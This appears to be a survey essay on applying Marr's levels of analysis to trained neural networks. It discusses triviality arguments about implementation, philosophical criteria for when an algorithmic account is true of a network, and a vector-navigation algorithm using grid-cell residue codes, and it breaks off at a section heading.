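# Marr's levels applied to trained networks: testing whether a high-level account describes what the network does

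## Marr's three levels and what they mean for a trained network

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways to describe any system that processes information, such as a brain, a calculator or a computer program. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level covers which representations the system uses and which steps transform them. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, developed the scheme with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s, and it became a standard framework in cognitive science.

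More recently, researchers have applied Marr's scheme to artificial neural networks. Nobody writes down the method such a network uses to solve its task, yet people often talk as if they knew it. For example, they say that an agent in a virtual maze computes the direction and distance to its goal. This claim is at the algorithmic level. It may describe quantities and operations inside the network, or it may only be a convenient summary of how the agent moves. Marr's scheme helps distinguish the two possibilities.

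### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units. Each unit holds a number, its activation. To get that number, the unit multiplies the activations that feed into it by other numbers, the weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Units come in layers. If x is the list of activations in one layer, W the table of weights and b the list of constants, then the next layer's activations are

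h = f(Wx + b).

Computing the layers in this way, from input to output, is called the forward pass. A recurrent network also feeds its activations back into itself at the next time step, so that h_t = f(Wh_{t−1} + Ux_t + b), where U is a second table of weights for the new input. Its activations can therefore carry a memory of earlier inputs. This helps an agent that has to find its way, because a single view of a corridor is rarely enough to determine where the agent is.

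Training adjusts a network's weights, which start at random values, to lower the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse by the designers' standard. A program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. (For agents that learn from rewards, a shortage of reward takes the place of error.) The designers choose the loss, the data and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), but not the method the trained network uses to get from input to output.

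### From four levels to three

Marr's scheme started with four levels, which Marr and Poggio (1976) set out in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms that implement the algorithm, and the hardware. An earlier version came from Poggio's work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, and its top level was the organism's behaviour. Poggio later recalled that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. A record of behaviour covers only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a computation is a function with a value for every input, and one can ask why a system should compute that function rather than another.

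*From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) uses the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Mathematicians define it without mentioning any machine. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial method, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical method.

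By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, mapping 3 and 4 to 7. Marr also explained that it adds rather than multiplies because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A shopper who buys an item and returns it should have spent nothing. According to Marr, these rules define addition, so the task determines which function the register must compute.

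The rules on Marr's list don't quite single out ordinary addition, because addition that wraps round, as minutes do at sixty, also obeys them. A cash register that wrapped at 100 would satisfy every rule and still show 20 for a bill of 120. So even for a cash register, a careful description of the task can fit more than one function.

At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation, which Marr defines as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal, and powers of two are easy to recognize in binary. The choice of representation also affects which algorithms are practical. To add decimal numbers, one can add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds nine, and move left. Addition is awkward with Roman numerals, and multiplication is worse.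 At the implementation level, an electronic cash register carries out the steps with wires and transistors and a mechanical one uses mechanical parts, while a child with a pencil may be using the same algorithm as either.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What function, and why that one? | Addition, because of what a bill has to satisfy | The mapping from inputs to outputs, and its fit to the task |
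| Algorithmic | Which representations and which steps? | Decimal digits, added from right to left with carrying | Unknown when training ends |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Weights, units and activations |

### Where each level stands after training

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) was an early attempt to bring Marr's levels into machine learning. It used them to sort out debates about methods, but did not apply them to what a trained network has learned. One of its examples was DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of the reward each action will bring, and the network belongs to the implementation level. This analysis can be correct without explaining how the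 trained network gets from pixels to a move. Davies and Khakzar (2024) raised this objection in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They argued that analysing the learning process is separate from analysing what the network has come to represent and which algorithm it has learned.

The natural starting point for a computational-level account of a trained network is its training objective, or loss. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out that the objective is one of the few things people understand well about these systems, because people wrote it. For a language model, the objective is usually to predict the next word or part of a word, so one can expect the model to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4 (2023) to count the letters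 in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The number 30 appears more often in writing than 29. Someone who saw only the lists of 30 would have wrongly concluded that the function the model computes is the number of letters.

The task and the loss suggest which function a network computes, but they don't determine it. Training covers a finite set of examples, and many functions agree on those examples but differ on other inputs. If every training sum came to less than 100, ordinary addition and addition that wraps around at 1,000 would have the same loss. Training also usually doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, so the network may only approximate the function its designers intended.

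The question of why a function suits the task also applies to trained networks. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate it with a brainstem circuit that turns eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals. The circuit integrates velocity, or adds it up over time, because the position of an eye is the integral of its velocity. Another function, such as factorising the inputs, would not move the eye to the right place. The same reason would apply to a network that has to track its own position by adding up its movements.

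A trained network can be measured completely at the implementation level. Anyone who holds the weights can read every one of them and record every activation on any input. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable, and some have asked how much it would help. *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment, and argues that such data would not tell anyone how to treat depression or teach a class. Two real cases suggest the same. Researchers mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts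 that their analysis found parts of the chip with apparent preferences just like those of single neurons in sensory cortex. These preferences did not reveal how the chip works, which is known because people designed it.

A printout of the weights falls short of an algorithm, partly because it contains no variables. It may show that unit 212 has an activation of 0.7, but not that this number is part of an estimate of position. It also includes details that do not affect the network's outputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the printout but not the outputs, and a layer of 100 units allows more than 10^157 such reorderings. Moreover, a reader of the printout can predict the output for a new input only by running the network. Marr made the same complaint about researchers in artificial intelligence who offered a working program as a theory.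 The printout arguably leaves even the implementation level unfinished, because that level concerns how the representations and steps are realised, and until somebody has identified the steps, nobody can say which weights realise them.

An account at the algorithmic level should distinguish a network that adds by carrying from one that has memorised a table of sums, even if both have the same layers. Describing the forward pass (multiply, add, apply f, go on to the next layer) does not do this, because the same description fits every network with that architecture, including one with random weights that can do nothing. Davies and Khakzar call this kind of application of Marr's levels trivial. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that a network whose architecture engineers modelled on a known algorithm may not implement that algorithm after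 training, since the architecture and the learned weights determine the computation together.

### How loosely the levels constrain each other

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The looseness is why knowledge of one level does not deliver the next. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, uses sorting as the example. Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts the two parts. Both compute the same function, and either can run on many kinds of machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts this in mathematical form, with a set of possible states for each level and a map from each level to the one above:

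g: S_impl → S_alg and h: S_alg → S_comp.

Both maps are many-to-one. Two systems in the same implementation state must be in the same algorithmic state, but systems that share an algorithmic state can differ in implementation. For a trained network, researchers know the implementation state S_impl exactly, but they have to propose the algorithmic state S_alg and the map g themselves.

The looseness also limits what we can conclude from a good fit to behaviour. Networks trained on language, computer code or mathematics often produce outputs that closely follow symbolic rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that such rules can be the right account at the computational level even if the underlying mechanism has no symbols and only closely approximates the rules.

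Marr's levels constrain one another only loosely, but those constraints can still help identify an algorithm. If we know that a program sorts, we can time it on longer and longer lists to help tell which algorithm it uses, because the running time of bubble sort grows much faster than that of quicksort. Timing is less useful for a simple feedforward network, whose forward pass takes the same number of operations whatever the answer. Its errors can still be informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms fail in very different ways under strain. The implementation also constrains the algorithm. A four-layer network has too few layers to carry across twenty digits one after another, so if it adds such long numbers correctly, it must use a more parallel method.

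### Proposals to use the levels in interpretability

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines its mechanistic branch as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, so its goal is at Marr's algorithmic level. According to He and colleagues, researchers should state the level of their main claim. For example, "the model can complete sentences grammatically" is a claim at the computational level. "The model first finds the subject, then works out whether it is singular or plural, and then matches the verb" is a claim at the algorithmic level. "A certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number" is a claim at the implementation level. Evidence for a claim at one level is not automatically evidence for claims at the others, though papers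 can shift between levels.

He and colleagues also sort research methods by level, as do Ku and colleagues. Ku and colleagues place the tools of cognitive psychology, such as analysing patterns of error and judgements of similarity, at the algorithmic level. They place work on activations, including experiments that replace some of them, at the implementation level. The two groups disagree about where to place the study of the geometry of representations, meaning the shapes that patterns of activity form. He and colleagues count it as algorithmic, while Ku and colleagues count it as implementation. The disagreement is small, but it concerns the boundary between these two levels, where critics say the scheme is weakest.

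### Doubts about the scheme

Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, criticises Marr for favouring the computational level. The criticism is fair, because Marr called that level critically important and compared studying only neurons to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Pillow adds that starting from theory has a poor record. It worked for easy problems, such as locating a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, but Marr's own theory of vision led to dead ends, and learning algorithms with large datasets overtook it. Researchers discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about, through recordings rather than from any theory of what navigation requires.

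This is a strong argument against an order of work, but a weaker one against the distinctions between levels, because a researcher who starts from recordings still has to find out what function the system computes and by what steps. Bechtel and Shagrir defend the levels on this ground, arguing that each answers a question the others leave open. Interpretability research also has the opposite bias. He and colleagues find that most of it concentrates on implementation and that the computational level gets the least attention. Pillow also complains that recurrent networks could be placed at any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem. That seems right, but it isn't a problem if the levels describe claims about a network rather than the network itself.

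Love would start at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. Computational-level theories are too flexible, since a theorist whose account of ideal behaviour fails can revise the assumptions about the task until it fits. Implementation data do not supply the concepts needed to state a theory. An algorithmic model specifies particular representations and steps, so researchers can test it against both the function being computed and the hardware. Love gives an example from studies of how people learn categories. In one model, people compare a new item with remembered examples, and in another with an average. Behaviour on one task did not favour either model, but changes in brain activity tracked the internal state of the first more closely. The comparison assumes that a correct model's internal states will show up in the brain measurements. Researchers studying a navigating agent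 would similarly write down rival algorithms before looking inside it.

Neural networks blur the algorithmic and implementation levels, as Ku and colleagues concede, and this is the most serious doubt about applying Marr's levels to them. An ordinary computer program can be moved to another chip, but a network's weights are both the program and the machinery. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying that if the connection is the computation, then Marr was simply wrong. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a debate, ongoing since 1982, about whether the levels are independent.

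Bechtel and Shagrir argue that some patterns of organisation produce the same result in very different materials. For example, two components that suppress each other, whether genes or something else, can form a switch that stays on or off, and an engineer can explain the switch without saying what the components are. Whether a given network contains such a pattern is an empirical question. If one short description, for instance in terms of position and goal, holds for several networks that started from different random weights, it captures something that a list of weights does not. It is also possible that no description shorter than the weights is accurate, in which case the network has no separate algorithmic level to discover.

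## What it takes for a high-level account to be true of a network

Claiming that a network computes a vector to its goal means matching the network's states to the states of an algorithm. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such matches are far too easy to find. He offered a proof that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine defined by its states and a table of which state follows which. The philosopher John Searle held that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. If such arguments also work for networks, the vector account and every rival account are all true of a navigating agent.

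### The triviality argument

Take a counter that goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Putnam's argument that a rock implements this counter, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs in detail, rests on three premises:

1. A system implements an automaton during some period if someone can assign the system's physical states to the automaton's states so that each change in the system matches a row of the table.
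2. Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, may stand for a single state of the automaton.
3. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it.

Now watch the rock for six minutes and give its state in each minute a name.

| Minute | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
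| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If we count "s₁ or s₄" as 0, "s₂ or s₅" as 1, and "s₃ or s₆" as 2, the rock went through the counter's states in the right order, so by the first premise it implemented the counter. The argument doesn't depend on any special feature of the rock or the counter. With other labels, the same six minutes count as a countdown or six steps of a chess program.

The trick also works on recordings from a network. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps through a maze and its activations are different at every step. Anyone can label each set of activations with the true direction and distance to the goal at that step. The labels will fit perfectly, but only because the person took them from a map of the maze.

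### Chalmers's reply

Some critics reject the second premise because "s₁ or s₄" doesn't look like a natural state. Chalmers doesn't challenge that premise, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support the objection. He rejects the first premise instead. An automaton's table covers what would follow each state however the system came to be in it, while Putnam's construction covers only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. The construction also ignores rows of the table that the run never reached. For example, suppose the counter has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any state. Nobody pressed the button between 12:00 and 12:06, and nothing about the rock determines what would have happened if somebody had.

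Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to show that requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a fixed sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Each dial setting gives a new sequence of states to label, enough to cover every row of the table, and the clock makes the transitions reliable. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to be interesting.

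Even with inputs and outputs added, the definition can count a machine as implementing an algorithm it does not run. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers shows that if the first machine also has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, it satisfies the definition of implementing the prime checker. A system with the correct behaviour and a rich enough memory would therefore satisfy the definition for any algorithm with that behaviour. This matters for recurrent networks, whose activity can carry a record of past inputs.

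Chalmers's remedy is to divide the automaton's state into components, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Each component must take the right next value for every combination of the others, including combinations that never came up. In a navigating agent, one region might hold the position and another the goal. If someone changed only the goal region, the agent would have to continue correctly from the old position and the new goal. A relabelled input memory fails this test because mixing parts from different histories produces the wrong next states. A fake could pass only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger than at the start.

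This reply rules out the rock and the wall, but it leaves several questions open. Chalmers thinks the exploding fakes should not count as implementations even in principle, and suggests that a further condition, such as a uniform mechanism behind each transition, might exclude them. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory may keep one variable in different places at different times.

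Requiring separate regions is certainly too strict for networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Researchers studying it could find no group of units that stood for "the first pair match". They found the variable only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the activity along new axes, each a weighted sum of many units. But a theorem from 2025 shows that if any map is allowed, not only rotations, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

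One proposal for limiting the maps between an account and a network comes from neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a model should map onto a brain by the same kind of map that aligns one individual's brain with another's. The equivalent for networks would be to allow only the kinds of map needed to align two networks that started from different random weights. The advantage is that nobody chooses the map to make a favoured algorithm fit.

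Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, a weaker result than Putnam's. Bishop uses it to argue against the idea that mental states are states of a computer. The result is not much of a problem for someone who wants to understand a network, because a trace only records what happened, and the point of finding an algorithm is to know what the network would do in other circumstances.

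### Four different claims

When people say that a network uses an algorithm, they may be making any of four claims. For vector navigation these are:

- Prediction: the account correctly predicts where the agent goes.
- Decoding: someone can read the account's variables, such as position, from the network's activations.
- Use: the agent's movements depend on those variables, so that if someone changes the internal position, the agent sets off in the direction that would be right from the new position.
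- Steps: the network combines the variables by the operation in the account, here by subtracting position from goal.

A pair of small circuits that Geiger and colleagues describe shows how these come apart. Both circuits solve the task with two pairs of objects. Call the inputs A₁ to A₄, and write [x = y] for 1 if x and y match and 0 if they don't. The first circuit works in two stages:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], output = [B₁ = B₂].

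The second circuit also has a part D₁ = [A₁ = A₂], but another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output just copies D₂.

Suppose the account is the two-stage algorithm and each input is 0 or 1. Both circuits give the right answer on all sixteen combinations, so prediction succeeds for both. Decoding also succeeds for both, since in the second circuit D₁ shows whether the first pair match, and the second pair match exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But holding B₁ at the wrong value flips the first circuit's answer, while holding D₁ at the wrong value leaves the second circuit's output unchanged, so the second circuit contains the information about whether the first pair match but doesn't use it.

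A network can also use the variables in an account without carrying out the steps the account describes. An agent on a grid of 100 squares might store its position in one group of units and its goal in another, then look up the direction in a memorised table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of squares. If someone alters the stored position, the agent heads in the right direction for the altered position. It uses both position and goal, but it never subtracts one from the other. Testing the agent on pairs of squares left out of training would reveal the difference. Subtraction handles a new pair in the same way as any other pair with the same displacement, whereas the table has no reliable entry for it.

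An account can also predict a network's behavior poorly when the network does carry out the stated steps. For example, the network might subtract position from goal correctly, but another pathway, such as one that avoids walls, might then determine the move.

### What different philosophers require

Mechanists set a strict requirement because they hold that to explain something is to describe the parts that produce it and how they work together. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables should correspond to the mechanism's components or their properties, and the mathematical dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations between the components.

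One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. When people wag their two index fingers in alternation and speed up, they slip into moving them in step. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

As the movement gets faster, b/a falls, and below 1/4 the alternating pattern becomes unstable. The equation predicts the switch, but a and b do not stand for anything in particular in the nervous system, so on the mechanists' view it describes the switch without explaining it. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* notes a similar weakness in early computer simulations of vision. Their symbols and operations might produce the phenomenon, but nobody needed to believe that the visual system contains them. Philosophers call these "how-possibly" models, in contrast to "how-actually" models, which describe the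 real components.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, and Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, object that some good explanations in neuroscience don't meet the mapping requirement. They argue in part that very different mechanisms can show the same behaviour, and that a model that leaves out the differences can explain why. This seems right for some questions, including many at Marr's computational level, such as why integrating velocity is useful for tracking position. It is less helpful for defending the claim that a particular network subtracts two vectors, since that claim is already about what happens inside the network.

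Daniel Dennett asks for much less. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. In the example of the grid of 100 squares, a full record of the agent's first moves has 10,000 entries. If "go in the direction of the goal" is right for 9,800 of them, the rule plus a list of the 200 exceptions is far shorter than the record, so the pattern counts as real. Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which pattern is the true one.

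This standard is attractive for talk about beliefs and goals, which Dennett mainly had in mind. It is too lenient for the vector account, at least when the data are movements, because the agent with the memorised table passes. One could instead look for compressible patterns in the activations and in the effects of changing them, but the compression test would then include most of what the mechanists wanted.

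Frances Egan separates the computation a system performs from what that computation is about. On her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the steps it uses, and the internal states involved. These states are real, but describing one as representing an edge or a place adds a gloss, a convenient way for researchers to connect the computation with the task that interests them. If a network that navigates a maze were instead wired to instruments in a factory, so that the numbers it subtracted were temperatures, it would perform the same computation, but nothing in it would represent a place. Egan would therefore treat "knows where it is" as part of the gloss, even when "subtracts one pair of numbers from another" is literally true of the network.

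Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists need such descriptions to pick out the internal states. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan moves content outside the theory mainly to avoid explaining it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also defends an explanatory role for content against Egan's argument. The objection has some force for networks. Researchers usually find a position code by looking for activity that varies with position, so they have the gloss before they work out the arithmetic. But this concerns how people discover the code, and Egan could accept it.

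On Nicholas Shea's account, an internal state represents position if it carries information about position and the system's success at its task depends on that information. For a network, training can determine what counts as success. Geiger and colleagues adopt related criteria from earlier work by Harding: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. An agent's position code meets the third criterion if it can have the value for the south corridor while the agent is in the north corridor, causing the agent to turn the wrong way.

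### When a cause is only a cause

Neuroscientists' evidence often falls well short of these criteria. In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) observe that experiments typically correlate neural activity with a stimulus or a behaviour, and that people then commonly call the activity a representation. The three treat correlation as only one of four criteria for representation.

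Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make the ingredients more precise. If s is a feature of the world and r a neural response, they define

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s) and specificity = I(s; r) / H(r),

where H measures uncertainty in bits and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a maze has four equally likely rooms, and a unit is active in the two northern rooms and silent in the other two. The room carries two bits of uncertainty, and the unit removes one of them, so its sensitivity to the room is 1/2. Its specificity is 1, because the room completely determines its activity. A further measure, invariance, concerns whether the response depends on other features once s is fixed.

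None of these measures shows that anything downstream uses the response. Activity can spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the task and still correlate with both stimulus and behaviour. Pohl and colleagues therefore add functionality, which concerns whether anything downstream uses the response, and they regard direct interventions as particularly valuable evidence for it. In one experiment they cite, researchers stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion, and the monkey's reports shifted towards that direction.

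The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey think that even this is not enough. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* (2026), they accept that representations exist at higher, cognitive levels, but argue that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations isn't evidence for them at all. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises their alternative, which is that a neural state may be a mere "causal mediator", a link in the chain between stimulus and response. The current in a doorbell wire correlates with visitors and makes the bell ring, even if someone sends the current through the wire directly, but we can explain all of this without supposing that the current represents a visitor. Krakauer and Ramsey would set a higher standard, which depends for instance on how higher-level computations use the state.

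Aizawa's *Evidence for Representation* defends a different approach, in which scientists infer states they can't observe because those states would best explain what they do observe. This is a reasonable way to form the hypothesis that an agent has an internal position. But researchers can record and change every activation in a trained network, so they have little reason to rely on inference alone.

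Krakauer and Ramsey's argument is about brains, but it also exposes a weakness in one kind of evidence about networks. Suppose that raising the activity of certain units makes an agent turn left, and that these units are normally active when the goal is on the left. Both results would occur if the units encoded the direction of the goal, but also if they only linked a familiar view to a left turn. To favour the vector account, one would have to show that the same position code combines with many goals and gives the right direction for each. The evidence that answers the doorbell objection therefore also helps to show whether the network carries out the stated steps.

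| Position | Prediction | Decoding | Use | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Craver | Needed, but not enough | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Dennett | Enough, if the account also compresses the data | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Egan | Needed, but not enough | Part of the gloss, where it links a state to the world | Needed, for the internal states | Needed, in mathematical terms |
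| Shea | Errors allowed | Needed | Needed | Needed in so far as they explain success at the task |
| Krakauer and Ramsey | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough if the state only passes on a cause | Needed, in operations that consume the state |

### Faithful explanations

Interpretability researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the network's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who set out this distinction for language systems in 2020, argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because almost any explanation simpler than the network will leave something out. For example, an account of a navigating agent might be faithful in open rooms but not in narrow corridors.

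Geiger and colleagues point out that a high-level account can match a network so exactly that it no longer counts the network's mistakes as mistakes. Suppose a network follows the two-stage algorithm except on one input, where it treats a mismatched pair as a match. A modified algorithm with that mistake built in fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network has made no mistake, because its internal variable has the value it should have. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the original algorithm, which is simpler but fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm if it predicts better on new inputs.

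They also defend a liberal definition of implementation based on causal abstraction, in which interventions on a network and on an algorithm have matching effects. If the definition allows complicated enough interventions, even the circuit that ignores D₁ implements the two-stage algorithm. They accept this result, but add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little, particularly about untested inputs.

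One could instead make limits on the map from activations to variables part of the standard for truth, which is closer to what people mean when they say that an agent computes a vector. The account is then true of a network if, over a stated range of situations, the network uses position and goal and combines them by something equivalent to subtraction. The map must come from a limited class that the researchers chose before seeing which algorithm would fit, and it must also work on situations they did not use to find it.

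## Writing down the vector account of navigation and its rivals

"The agent navigates by vectors" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how the agent estimates its position or what it would do if the estimate were wrong. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) makes the claim precise for mammals at each of Marr's three levels. At the computational level, the problem is to find the displacement between two places from the brain's codes for them. The paper then gives an algorithm that solves this problem and several circuits that could implement it. For a trained network, such as the maze agent that DeepMind researchers described in 2018, the vector account and its rivals also need to be specified at all three levels.

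### The vector algorithm

Let x be the agent's position, v its velocity, θ its heading and g its goal. In an open arena, the algorithm is:

1. Update the position by path integration: x ← x + vΔt, where Δt is the length of a time step.
2. On reaching the reward, store the goal: g ← x.
3. Subtract: d = g − x.
4. Turn from θ to the direction of d, move forward, and stop when d is close to zero.

For example, suppose the agent is at (3, 1), facing north, and has stored a goal at (7, 4). The displacement d is (4, 3), so the goal is 5 units away, 37° north of east, and the agent should turn 53° to the right.

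Suppose someone changes the internal position to (7, 1) without moving the agent. The displacement becomes (0, 3). The agent should go straight ahead for 3 units and stop at (3, 4), which is 4 units west of the goal. An account that only summarised the agent's usual behaviour would not predict this mistake.

| Variable | What changes it | What it affects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
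| Position x | The agent's own movement | The displacement | Altering it leaves the agent's course unchanged |
| Goal g | Reaching a reward | The displacement | With another goal's code in its place, the agent still heads for the old goal |
| Displacement d | A change in x or g | Turning and stopping | It differs between two pairs of places that are equally far apart in the same direction |
| Heading θ | Turning | The size of the next turn | Altering it leaves the next turn unchanged |

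An agent that can see may also use sight to correct its estimate of its position. Bush and colleagues point out that animals need some such correction because small errors in path integration add up. If the estimate is altered, an agent that sees familiar walls might correct it within a few steps, so its first moves after the change are the most informative.

### Subtraction with a periodic code

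The algorithm does not specify how a network should represent a position, but grid cells suggest one way. They come in modules, and the cells in a module share the same spacing but fire at shifted places. A module's activity therefore shows where the animal is within one repeat of the grid pattern but not which repeat it is in, much as a minute hand shows the minutes but not the hour.

Suppose a track has places numbered 0 to 11, and two modules with periods 3 and 4 encode them. The code for each place is its pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

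| | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Goal 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal minus position | 1 | 3 |

In the last column, 2 − 3 is −1, which wraps round to 3. To decode the difference, look for a displacement that fits both modules. The first allows 1, 4, 7 or 10 and the second allows 3, 7 or 11, so the answer is 7. But the code repeats every 12 steps, so 7 steps forward and 5 steps back look the same. The agent takes the shorter option and goes back 5 steps, from 7 to 2. (The difference has the same code as the agent's position only because of the numbers in this example.)

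The wrapping also limits the range. If the goal were 7 steps ahead, the agent would go 5 steps back. A code with 12 distinct positions therefore gives the right direction only for goals fewer than 6 steps away.

Mathematicians call this a residue number system. Burak, Brookings and Fiete proposed in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* that grid cells use a version of it, partly because it makes arithmetic easy. Subtracting 17 from 42 in decimal requires borrowing from the tens column, but with remainders each module subtracts separately. A few modules also cover a long range. With periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, every number below 1,007,760 has its own code. Real grid periods aren't whole numbers with no common factor, and neurons are imprecise, but Burak and colleagues still estimated that 12 modules with periods of 30 to 74 cm could cover a square 2 km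 across at a resolution of 6 cm.

Bush and colleagues give the general rule for reading a displacement from such a code. If module i has period sᵢ and the goal's phase differs from the current phase by Δpᵢ, then d has to satisfy

Δpᵢ/2π + nᵢ = d/sᵢ

for every module, where each nᵢ is a whole number of cycles. For example, with periods of 50, 30 and 20 cm, a goal 75 cm away is 1.5, 2.5 and 3.75 cycles away. The modules show only the fractions, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, but the shortest distance that fits all three is 75 cm, which is longer than the largest period.

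*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network could use the same code differently, with each module working out its own shortest displacement and the network averaging the results. In the example with periods 3 and 4, the first module would give +1 and the second −1. The average is zero, so the agent would stay where it is, 5 steps from its goal. Averaging works when the largest period is more than twice the distance to the goal and the number and spacing of the modules meet some further conditions. An agent that averages therefore fails at different distances from an agent that finds the common solution.

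The agent could also work in several steps instead of subtracting once. Bush and colleagues describe a "look-ahead" circuit that simulates movement along a line until the simulated position matches the goal. They treat it as another implementation of vector navigation, but its steps differ from subtraction, and it takes longer when the goal is farther away. Wang and colleagues trained a planning network only on targets within one second's travel. It could then plan routes to targets 10 or 20 seconds away along a winding path, and it took shortcuts. They explain this as a chain of small moves from one grid code to the next. "The agent computes a vector" could describe any of these methods, so researchers have to state which one they mean.

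### The common-shift test

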